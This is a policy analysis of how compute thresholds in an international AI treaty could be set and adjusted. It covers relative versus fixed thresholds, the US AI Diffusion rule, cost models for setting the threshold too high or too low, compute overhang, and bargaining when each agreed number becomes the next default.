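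Epoch AI reached a similar result from other inputs, including investment in the largest run, the performance of chips and the length of training. It counts only notable models, and treats a model and its later refinements as one. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run has grown by only 11 percent a year since 2010, and the median forecast for 2030 is 11. But that forecast depends on how many companies keep up with the leader. It falls to 3 if only one or two do, and rises to 56 if investment booms and spreads.

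These forecasts are hard to check against actual figures for 2026. Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but that count probably dates from 2025, and no later one appears to be public. Some developers don't publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute, so Epoch estimated it from benchmark scores.

### How fast the threshold rises

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run would start at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and loosen exactly as fast as that run grows. If the largest run starts at *M*₀ and grows *h*-fold a year, then after *t* years

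*T*(*t*) = *k* × *M*₀ × *h*^*t*.

If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, the threshold rises by a factor of 4^5, or about a thousand, in five years. The last column of the table also assumes that efficiency triples each year.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Rise in the threshold after five years | Threshold after five years, in FLOP | What it is worth, in FLOP at starting efficiency |
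|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 98 times | 4.9 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 4-fold | 1,024 times | 5.1 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^31 |
| 5-fold | 3,125 times | 1.6 × 10^29 | 3.8 × 10^31 |

Growth may well slow. According to Epoch AI, longer training times account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop increasing. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and that its plans imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year until 2027. Those plans are in gigawatts, and newer chips do more computation with the same power, so OpenAI's computation should grow somewhat faster.

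A relative threshold also works like a waiting period. A run the size of today's largest stays above the threshold for

log(1/*k*) / log *h* years,

or about 1.7 years if *k* is one tenth and growth is fourfold. But developers will soon be able to match today's largest model with a smaller run. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, the time before they can match it without supervision is only

log(1/*k*) / log(*h* × *g*) years.

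With threefold gains, inspectors would have about 11 months to learn what a new level of capability can do before anyone could train a model to that level without oversight. Setting the threshold at one hundredth of the largest run would double that time.

### The American rule that followed open models

The nearest legal precedent is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion rule. It introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights, if training took 10^26 operations or more. A note to the rule then exempted some of these models. It asked how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open-weight model on common benchmarks. Any closed model trained with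 fewer was exempt. If that number is *P*, the licence requirement began at

max(10^26, *P*).

At the time, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed number probably applied at first. Stronger open models would eventually have raised *P* above that number. The Bureau reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model weaker than one they can download. It also expected foreign developers to keep producing capable models, which would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective.

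The exemption could only grow, because the note says that *P* "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. A treaty that limits dangerous capabilities would need its threshold to fall as algorithms improve, because of effective drift. The rule was not fully automatic either. Exporters could classify their own models only if they relied on the Bureau's guidance or on technical opinions from two other government bodies, and otherwise they had to ask the Bureau. A threshold tied to FLOP alone would avoid these judgments about capability.

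Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and the Bureau would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Steptoe. The administration objected to the whole framework, saying it would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. Because the moving threshold never operated, treaty drafters can copy its legal text but have no evidence of how well it works.

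### A ban that follows the runs it limits

The American threshold was tied to open-weight models, which were exempt from the rule and so could keep advancing regardless of what it required of closed models. A ban with a threshold tied to the largest training run, however, limits the same runs that set its threshold.

MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. If a treaty set the threshold at *k* times the largest training run to date, with *k* at 1/500, and everyone obeyed, no run would exceed Grok 4's total and the threshold would stay at 10^24 FLOP. The same is true for any *k* below 1, so the rule drifts in the same way as a fixed threshold.

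The ban shrinks if it follows the largest run of the previous year instead. Let *T*ₙ be the ban in year *n* and *M*ₙ the largest run in that year. If everyone obeys, *M*ₙ cannot exceed *T*ₙ, so

*T*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *M*ₙ ≤ *k* × *T*ₙ.

With *k* at one half, the ban threshold would at least halve every year. With *k* at 1/500, it would fall from 10^24 to at most 2 × 10^21 FLOP in one year, which is below MIRI's monitoring threshold. The ban threshold would fall faster if developers used less compute than allowed, and a year without any training would reduce it to zero. Developers would therefore have a reason to train up to the limit every year, whether or not they needed the model.

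If *k* is above 1, one party with enough chips can raise the ban threshold for everyone by training up to the limit, and the others cannot prevent this by limiting their own runs. The treaty would also have to fix the dates on which the threshold changes. If *k* were 2 and the threshold rose immediately after each run, a facility with 100,000 H100s at full speed could raise it from 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP with five runs in less than four days.

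The table assumes that everyone obeys, that the number changes once a year, and that somebody always trains up to the limit.

| What the ban follows | *k* | Ban after five years, compared with the start | Permitted capability, with threefold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run to date | Below 1 | Unchanged | 243 times |
| Largest run of the previous year | 1/3 | 1/243 | Unchanged |
| Largest run of the previous year | 1/2 | 1/32 | 7.6 times |
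| Either | 2 | 32 times | 7,776 times |
| Either | 4 | 1,024 times | About 250,000 times |

A shrinking relative ban is in effect a schedule of cuts whose speed depends on what developers train, so drafters who want cuts would do better to write the schedule into the treaty. A multiple above 1 makes sense only for a treaty that aims to slow AI development. With *k* at 2, for example, the largest run could at most double each year instead of growing fivefold. Such a multiple would not suit MIRI's purpose, because the amount of computation needed to produce a dangerous system does not depend on how much anyone has used before. MIRI stresses that nobody knows that amount.

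Relative thresholds are better suited to supervision under a treaty that lets the frontier advance. Scholefield and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of treaty, with audits above a compute threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their threshold could follow the largest run if the parties accept that supervision will loosen over time.

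In MIRI's draft, a monitoring threshold tied to the largest training run would achieve little, because the ban stops the growth that the threshold is meant to follow. It could even do harm, because a threshold of one hundredth of the largest run to date would start at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the ban, so no legal run would need supervision. Drafters could prevent this by counting only runs that began after the treaty took effect. The monitoring threshold could then never exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft, as long as the ban stayed at 10^24 FLOP.

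### Secret, inflated and outlying runs

A relative threshold depends on an accurate record of the largest training run. Grok 4 was about 17 months old in December 2026, and if the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year, it has reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer of such a run has kept its compute secret, and Grok 4 is still the largest run on record, a threshold of one tenth is 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26. This error is fairly safe, because inspectors then supervise more runs than the treaty intended. The greater danger is that a developer who hides a run also escapes supervision, but any threshold has that problem.

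Exaggeration is worse, because a company that overstated its largest run tenfold would raise the threshold tenfold and might exempt its own next models from supervision. The treaty should therefore count only runs that inspectors have verified, for example from the number of chips and how long they ran. If training above the threshold is banned, the treaty must also exclude illegal runs, or a violation would raise the limit for everyone.

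It is harder to decide whether the record should include runs in states outside the treaty. Including them means an outsider can loosen the treaty's limit, but excluding them may force members to accept limits that their rivals ignore. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the first approach when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, wherever that open model came from.

A genuine training run can also distort the threshold. If one company trains a model with ten times as much computation as anyone before it, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run rises to the previous record. Almost every other developer then falls outside supervision, although their models are as capable as before. A treaty could avoid this by tying the threshold to the fifth-largest run. Epoch AI similarly defines frontier models as those in the top five by training computation at release.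 The ranking should include only one run per developer, since otherwise a single rich company could fill the top five places. Drafters could also limit how much the threshold may rise in a year.

### Training in several stages

If pretraining and each later stage count separately, a developer can keep every stage below the threshold while the total exceeds it.

The AI Diffusion rule added fine-tuning and other later training to the pretraining total. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it, though never the same operation twice. People who continued to train an open-weight model had an allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of *P*,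 whichever was higher, so their allowance would also have grown as open models improved.

A relative threshold has to count compute the same way for the record run and for every new run. If the record includes all stages of training, a threshold of one tenth of the record is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and the same amount on later stages should come under supervision, but would avoid it by reporting only pretraining.

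If developers keep updating a model for years, its total training compute could eventually set the record and raise the threshold without any single large run. To prevent this, the treaty could count every stage of training toward whether a model needs supervision, but only the last year or two toward the record. Inspectors would also have to add up training compute across sites, since Epoch AI expects that developers may spread their runs over more clusters once they cannot make them last longer.

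## Is it safer for a deadlocked threshold to drift tighter or looser?

A threshold tied to the largest training run loosens during a deadlock, and a schedule of cuts tightens. A frozen number also loosens in effect, because it permits more capable models every year. Nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, so negotiators have to decide which mistake they would rather risk. If the threshold is too high, somebody may legally train a system that nobody can control, while a threshold that is too low deprives people of useful technology and, some critics think, also makes the world less safe.

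### MIRI's case for caution

MIRI wants a threshold that allows the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising catastrophic risk. It admits that setting the threshold too low would mean forgoing a huge amount of value, but considers setting it too high very dangerous and says nobody knows where the danger begins.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its training computation, but MIRI argues that they cannot show how much computation is dangerous. Someone would still have to connect loss to what a model can do in the real world, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its ban at 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much computation cannot produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

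Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff. The driver does not know where the edge is, so they should brake early. Effective drift strengthens this argument, because better methods lower the amount of compute that is dangerous and so bring the edge closer. Scher adds that a country can gain an advantage from its own nuclear weapon, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers too.

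The argument also rests on the size of the stakes. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. They accept that, besides the lost benefits, their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, creating some openings for authoritarian control and risking leaks of secrets through inspections.

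The comparison to a car stopping in fog near a cliff leaves out the harm of waiting, because people go on dying of disease and old age while AI development is on hold.

### What too low a number would cost

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his case on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 with it. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it still lengthens the average life when

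(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The conclusion is much less extreme once waiting can make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p* and falls at rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. The best wait is then

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years.

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this formula gives a wait of about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and about nine years when it starts at 50 percent. So even a calculation that counts only people alive today can support a long delay. Counting future generations too would give extinction far more weight. Bostrom does not endorse a particular policy, but Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring speed and finds that position abhorrent in present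 circumstances.

A compute ban would preserve some of the benefits in Bostrom's calculation. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and invites exceptions for medical technology. Reed, summarising an interview with a researcher, reports the view that society could spend years learning to use current models better even if nobody trained new ones.

Some of the loss would still be large. Gan (2026) uses illustrative inputs in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to calculate what customers lose when a developer puts safety research first and then resumes its usual path. Under the most cautious policy, they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. If safety research is more productive, another policy reduces the losses to about 4 percent over five years and about half over the first two. The five-year losses are small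 only because development catches up after at most a year's delay, which a deadlocked treaty does not guarantee.

More people could also break a lower threshold, using clusters that are harder to find. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 would cost about $10,000. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computation is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent matters more as the threshold falls. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, 1 percent would be 100,000, which together could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours.

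*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, and would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. If so, a tight threshold could hold back careful developers more than careless ones.

Exemptions can concentrate power too. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exception for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. MIRI's draft has no such general exception, but it favours whoever already owns the largest models. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as the draft allows. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the limit stayed fixed, a newcomer training at the limit could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years. If the limit were also cut to a third each year,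 the newcomer could never legally catch up.

### A model with unequal costs

A simple model can weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let *D* be the smallest amount of computation that could produce a dangerous system with current methods, and *x* the ban threshold, both as base-10 logarithms. The ideal threshold is just below *D*, but nobody knows *D*. Suppose each order of magnitude by which *x* is too high costs *h*, and each order of magnitude by which it is too low costs *l*. The expected cost is then

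*h* × E[max(*x* − *D*, 0)] + *l* × E[max(*D* − *x*, 0)].

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that *D* lies below *x*. Raising the threshold slightly adds *h* × *F*(*x*) to the first term and removes *l* × (1 − *F*(*x*)) from the second. The cost is lowest when these are equal, so the best threshold satisfies

*F*(*x*) = *l* / (*l* + *h*).

Economists use the same rule to decide how many newspapers a newsvendor should order before knowing how many will sell. If a threshold that is too high does nine times as much harm as one that is too low, *F*(*x*) should be one tenth, which means the parties should choose a number that they think has only a 10 percent chance of being too high.

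The table assumes that beliefs about *D* follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, which corresponds to 10^25 FLOP.

| Cost of too high compared with too low | Acceptable chance that the ban is too high | Best ban if the standard deviation is 1 | Best ban if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 9 times | 10 percent | 5.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 99 times | 1 percent | 4.7 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^21 |

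With *h* = 9*l*, the best ban is far below the central guess, and greater uncertainty lowers it by another factor of more than four. These results illustrate the fog argument. MIRI's ban of 10^24 FLOP would be the best choice if *h* were about five times *l* in the less uncertain case, or about three times *l* in the more uncertain one.

The model also shows which direction of drift does more harm. Suppose the parties start at the best threshold for *h* = 9*l* and a standard deviation of one, and then cannot correct it. The next table gives the extra expected loss in multiples of *l*.

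| Size of the drift | If it is looser | If it is tighter |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Two orders of magnitude | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Loosening the threshold by one order of magnitude is about twice as bad as tightening it by the same amount, and loosening it by two is about four times as bad as tightening it by two. A frozen threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the dangerous amount of compute falls by 2.4 orders of magnitude in five years. If the parties learn nothing in that time, the chance that their threshold is too high rises from 10 to 87 percent, or to 62 percent if they began with the wider uncertainty. Even if efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, the chance rises to 40 percent, or to 27 percent with the wider uncertainty.

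These results depend on the assumed harms. Evasion, concentrated power and a sudden jump after the treaty fails would all make *l* larger, because a low threshold would then create danger as well as lose benefits. They would have to raise *l* ninefold to make drifting tighter as bad as drifting looser.

The linear cost of a high threshold is also debatable, because once a ban permits a fatal run, raising it further may hardly matter. If any ban above *D* costs a fixed amount *H*, the best threshold is where

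*f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)) = *l* / *H*,

and *f* is the probability density of *D*. With *H* = 10*l*, the ban should be 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP for a standard deviation of one and 6.6 × 10^22 for one and a half. The case for a number well below the central guess therefore does not depend on the linear form.

The mean of 10^25 FLOP is only an example. Grok 4's developers used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without producing superintelligence, so a mean of 10^25 would be appropriate for methods about 50 times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency tripled every year, such methods would arrive 3.6 years after Grok 4.

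A more basic objection is that training computation may be a poor guide to danger wherever the threshold is set. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's earlier critique, which called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". A threshold can miss the gains a model makes by working longer on each answer. It can also miss fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining.

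Hooker's critique is a better argument against freezing the threshold than for moving it in either direction. A weaker link between computation and danger makes *D* more uncertain, which lowers the best threshold when *h* exceeds *l*. But each cut also improves safety less, because more of the danger comes from things the threshold does not limit.

### When evidence should raise the number

Parties that favour a low threshold under uncertainty should be willing to raise it as they learn more. Suppose research reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1 but leaves the central guess at 10^25 FLOP. With *h* = 9*l*, the best threshold for a ban rises from 1.2 × 10^23 to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It would still rise if the central guess fell by less than a factor of 4.4.

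Direct tests can also justify an increase. If inspectors could show that no run up to 10^24 FLOP is dangerous with current methods, the parties could rule out every value of *D* below that level, and the best ban would rise to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP under either standard deviation. This is only twice the highest level tested, because larger runs would still be untested.

Such evidence also goes out of date. If efficiency triples each year, a test that cleared runs of 10^24 FLOP clears only runs of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later. The parties could rely on the evidence for longer if the treaty's research limits worked. MIRI says solid predictions might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data.

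*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that tests can also miss failures that nobody has thought of, so passing them should narrow the parties' uncertainty less than a proof of safety would. Progress in safety research can also raise the best ban threshold by making more capable systems safe to train, which increases *D*. If it instead made accidents less harmful and reduced *h* from nine times *l* to four times, the best ban threshold would rise from 5.2 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

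### Stored-up chips and methods

The overhang argument is that if the treaty fails, AI may advance much faster than it would have without a treaty. During a ban, companies may keep building data centres and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, developers can use all these gains at once.

The most detailed recent version responds to Plan A, a proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to slow work on AI software while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that computation would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, speeding up their own improvement. The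 AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computation makes this process about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A year of progress could take two weeks in the first case and a day in the second.

Forethought points to a second stockpile, made up of banned algorithms. Plan A would let companies publish new algorithms and then ban the use of the dangerous ones, so a state that left the deal could apply every banned method immediately. A compute threshold would not prevent such a stockpile either. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue.

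Growing stockpiles of compute may make an agreement more likely to fail, and its failure more harmful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together while their compute doubles every six months. At the start, a country that secretly resumes needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of pause it needs only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. With illustrative monitoring costs, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving these costs extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling them gives the countries too little reason to cooperate at any point.

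*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that is 29 percent over a five-year deadlock. The essay also warns that an early or badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off. Yet it puts the chance of a great future at 50 percent with ten years of crude, harsh compute caps and only 20 percent with no slowdown. These last two figures are one person's guesses, but that person takes the overhang seriously and still prefers the caps.

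A tighter threshold increases the jump after a treaty fails if the jump is measured from the largest training run the treaty allowed, but it may not if the jump is measured from the best models already in use. If a treaty fails after five years and somebody trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, that run is 1,000 times larger than anything allowed under a ban that stayed at 10^24, and about 240,000 times larger than anything allowed under a ban that fell threefold every year. MIRI's draft lets people go on using models such as Grok 4, and no new model would have passed Grok 4 by then under either ban. If methods had become 243 times better, the new run would be worth about 490 times Grok 4's in both cases. For the first five years or so, the jump from existing models therefore depends much more on chips and methods than on the threshold.

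It is also unclear whether a faster restart is always more dangerous. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a year's pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. This is because developers resume with more computation and so spend less time with risky models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk. The result assumes that the danger of moving to stronger models depends on how far developers go, not how fast. People who worry about an overhang disagree with that assumption.

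There is little historical evidence of sudden catch-up. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for cases in other fields and found none, though a comment on the post gives land speed records as a partial exception. This is weak evidence about AI, because few of those technologies are likely to have had an input that kept growing as fast as computing power does. The size of the jump depends partly on whether a developer that resumes larger runs returns to its old rate of progress or catches up with where it would have been. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists this as one of four considerations.

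The most direct remedy for a chip overhang is to limit chips. Raising the threshold would let developers use the stockpile more gradually, but it would also permit larger runs immediately. MIRI's draft tracks new chips and restricts research, which should reduce both stockpiles if the rules work. A treaty that limits only the size of training runs has less protection against an overhang, so under such a treaty the overhang is a serious argument against steep cuts to the threshold.

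### Which mistakes the parties can undo

A threshold that drifts too tight is easier to correct than one that drifts too loose. A government that trains too little this year can train more next year, but it cannot untrain a system that has escaped its control. Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue for holding back chips before software. If limits on chips prove too strict, governments can still build more, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres and factories.

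In a deadlock, however, the parties may not be able to use the choice they preserved. In the earlier example, the cautious party wants a ban at 10^23 FLOP and the permissive party wants one at 10^25. If scheduled cuts bring the threshold to 10^23, the cautious party will veto any increase. If the cuts overshoot to 10^22, both parties will want to raise it, but they will settle somewhere between 10^23 and 10^24. The permissive party never gets back to 10^25, even if most experts come to agree with it.

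A high threshold is just as hard to change as a low one, since the permissive party can veto any cut from 10^25. But during a deadlock, one dangerous training run under a high threshold may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while the harm from a low threshold builds up gradually. Some of that harm is also irreversible, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment it delays.

The case for a very low threshold weakens as the deadlock lasts longer. Suppose *h* = 9*l* for a deadlock of one year. If the cost of lost benefits triples over three years and the cost of a catastrophe stays the same, then *h* = 3*l*, and the best threshold for a ban rises from 5.2 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This somewhat overstates the change, because a longer deadlock also gives developers more chances to train a dangerous model.

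Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each time the pause is due to end, they may prefer to wait a little longer. A veto makes this easier, because a single government that prefers to wait can prolong the pause.

If the number is frozen, effective drift corrects a ban that starts ten times too low in about 2.1 years, assuming threefold yearly gains, without any vote. A ban that starts too high only gets worse. Parties that expect to freeze the number therefore have a reason to start low. Under a schedule that keeps pace with progress, however, a ban that starts too low stays too low. Drafters who choose a schedule could agree in advance on test results that would automatically pause the cuts or raise the number. Cautious states may accept such a clause more readily than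 a general right to halt the cuts, because it requires evidence of safety.

### Different answers for the ban and the monitoring threshold

The ban threshold in MIRI's draft is low enough only if nobody can build superintelligence below it with methods that predate the treaty. For the monitoring threshold to be low enough, 10^22 FLOP must be too little to build superintelligence even with methods that researchers have developed illegally since then.

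If inspectors can restrict supervised runs to approved techniques, better methods do not automatically loosen the ban on those runs. Nobody checks runs below the monitoring threshold, so every gain in efficiency loosens the limit there. If illegal research makes training 100 times as efficient, an undeclared run just under 10^22 FLOP can achieve what previously took almost 10^24 FLOP.

In a deadlock over MIRI's draft, lowering the monitoring threshold is therefore more urgent than lowering the ban threshold, and it does less harm if it proves unnecessary. A developer whose run is supervised unnecessarily loses some time and privacy but can still train the model, and the parties can end the supervision later. Declaring more runs also doesn't create a stockpile of chips or give any state a monopoly.

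Inspectors' capacity limits how far the threshold can safely tighten. If the number of declared runs grows tenfold and the staff does not grow, each run gets less attention, and inspectors may miss a dangerous one among the harmless ones. MIRI also wants the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists do not exceed it by accident.

How low the monitoring threshold must be depends partly on whether new methods work in small runs. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* attributes about 90 percent of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on scale. If that is right, undeclared runs would gain much less than the usual estimates of progress suggest.

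### Observations that would favour each direction

Parties that cannot agree on a number may still agree on what would change their minds.

| Observation | Direction it favours |
|---|---|
| Small, unsupervised runs become much more capable | Lower the monitoring threshold first |
| Supervised models near the ban show dangerous abilities that nobody predicted | Lower the ban |
| Research limits hold and methods hardly improve | Keep both thresholds |
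| Estimates of the dangerous amount become more precise without falling much | Raise the ban |
| Safety methods keep working on the most capable existing models | Raise the ban |
| Inspectors keep finding hidden clusters that could exceed the ban | Improve detection before lowering the ban further |
| Chip stocks grow quickly and a major party prepares to leave | Limit chips, or slow the cuts if that is impossible |
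| Developers that resume after a pause return only to their old rate of progress | Lower the ban with less fear of an overhang |
| Exempted states or companies pull far ahead | Narrow the exemptions, or raise the ban for everyone |

Some of these observations will come too late to help. Nobody can observe developers resuming after a worldwide pause until there has been one, and a hidden run may never be discovered. But every year the parties can measure the efficiency of small runs and count new chips, which would help them estimate how fast a frozen ban loosens and how large the jump would be if it ended.

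## Does an unwelcome default bring parties to agreement?

The argument for an unwelcome default is that parties who disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold may still agree on a number to avoid an outcome they all dislike. The objection is that any default hurts one side less than the other, and that side will wait rather than make a deal.

The two-party example, with ideal bans at 23 and 25 on the logarithmic scale, gives some support to each view. A default of 22 makes both parties want a settlement between 23 and 24. But the cautious party finds a year at 22 no worse than a year at 24, so it can hold out for 23 without losing anything. The permissive party finds a year at 22 one unit worse than a year at 23, so it will probably give in first.

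Effective drift weakens this pressure. With threefold yearly gains, a default frozen at 22 drifts to 23 in 2.1 years. Both parties' positions improve meanwhile without negotiation, so both have a reason to delay. After that, the cautious party has what it wants and vetoes any change. A default of 26 becomes worse for both parties every year, so the pressure to agree grows. Until they agree, however, developers may train ever more capable models.

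### Refusing a change that both parties want

Agreement can also be harder to reach when each agreed number becomes the next default. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled parties who bargain under this rule while their preferences change over time. The parties disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed from outside. If they are patient enough, they may never agree on anything, even when their preferences are very similar.

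Suppose the ban is at 10^24 FLOP and an accident makes both governments prefer 10^23 this year. The permissive government would gain three points from the tighter limit, but it expects to want the old limit back next year and knows that the cautious government will veto the change back. If it loses one point in each of the following five years, tightening leaves it two points worse off overall, so it refuses a limit that both governments want today. The cautious government may likewise refuse to loosen the ban for one safe project, because it might never get the old limit back.

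A limit that lasted one year and then returned to 10^24 would suit both. Emergency orders in MIRI's draft are likewise easier for a reluctant government to accept because they expire after thirty days.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) calculated how large the effect can be. Two parties repeatedly choose between two policies, and both must consent to a change. Party *k*'s preference for the second policy is

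θₖ = *m*ₖ + ε,

where *m*ₖ is its usual leaning and ε is a shock that affects both parties equally and changes each period. If the default were fixed, a party would vote for the second policy whenever θₖ was positive. When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default, it does so only if θₖ exceeds a cutoff *c*ₖ, which reflects the value of having a favourable default later.

In one example the parties' leanings are 1 and 0.01, so on average both favour the second policy, and each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before. The parties prefer different policies 34 percent of the time but vote differently 77 percent of the time. If the second party's leaning is −0.1 instead, they vote differently 92 percent of the time. This behaviour reinforces itself, because when each party expects the other to defend its favourite default, the default lasts longer, which makes it more valuable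 to defend.

The bias disappears if the default doesn't depend on the last decision. The parties can then vote for what suits them now without weakening their position later. An automatic sunset clause has this property if the rule always returns to the same fallback. A schedule or formula for a compute threshold would have it too, if any departure the parties agreed on was temporary. This is another argument for those rules, besides their ability to offset drift. However, the parties would still have to choose the fallback, and Dziuda and Loeper expect that bargaining over it could also become stuck.

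They also warn in their draft about one-way rules. A cautious drafter might let a simple majority tighten the ban but require unanimity to loosen it. In a three-party example with this structure, the middle party prefers the looser policy 69 percent of the time, so under majority rule that policy applies 69 percent of the time. If everyone voted on current preferences, the one-way rule would reduce this to 55 percent. But the middle party foresees that it could not undo a tightening, so it hardly ever agrees to one, and the looser policy applies 99.96 percent of the time.

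These results fit some disagreements over compute better than others. In the model, preferences swing back and forth, whereas efficiency gains push them in one direction. A government that wants a lower threshold this year because methods have improved will probably want an even lower one next year, so it has little reason to fear being stuck with it. The trap is more likely after an accident, or when a government expects safety research to justify a higher threshold soon.

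### Rules that continue and rules that lapse

A rule that lapses might avoid the problems of an evolving default. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) compares the two in a model where two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. Mandatory spending, such as Medicare (American health insurance for older people), continues until lawmakers change it, while discretionary spending stops unless they renew it.

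Mandatory spending provides more of the public good. Both parties also prefer it before they know how events will turn out, provided they are patient, power changes hands often and their aims are not too far apart. A programme that continues protects each party when the other controls the proposals. A compute limit that stays in force would similarly protect a cautious state when a less cautious government takes office in another country.

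That result holds for stable conditions. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) let the value of the public good change over time. If all spending lapses by default, the outcome depends on who makes the next proposal. If all spending continues by default, the parties may get stuck at an outdated level. Combining permanent and temporary spending avoids both problems. When both parties know they will want less spending later, the first proposer can set permanent spending at the later level and add temporary spending for now.

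For compute, this would mean a permanent ban on training above 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a one-year permission to train with up to 10^24 FLOP. When the permission ended, the threshold would fall to about a third of its level without a vote. This is a milder version of the expiring permission that falls back to 10^22 FLOP.

The simple combination works for two periods. Over a longer time, the parties need sunset clauses with well-chosen dates, or a rule that adjusts to conditions, like the rules that change unemployment benefits in the United States and Canada when unemployment rises. In the model, such a rule survives changes of power because no later proposer can find a change that benefits itself and is acceptable to the other party. A threshold tied to measured efficiency would follow the same principle.

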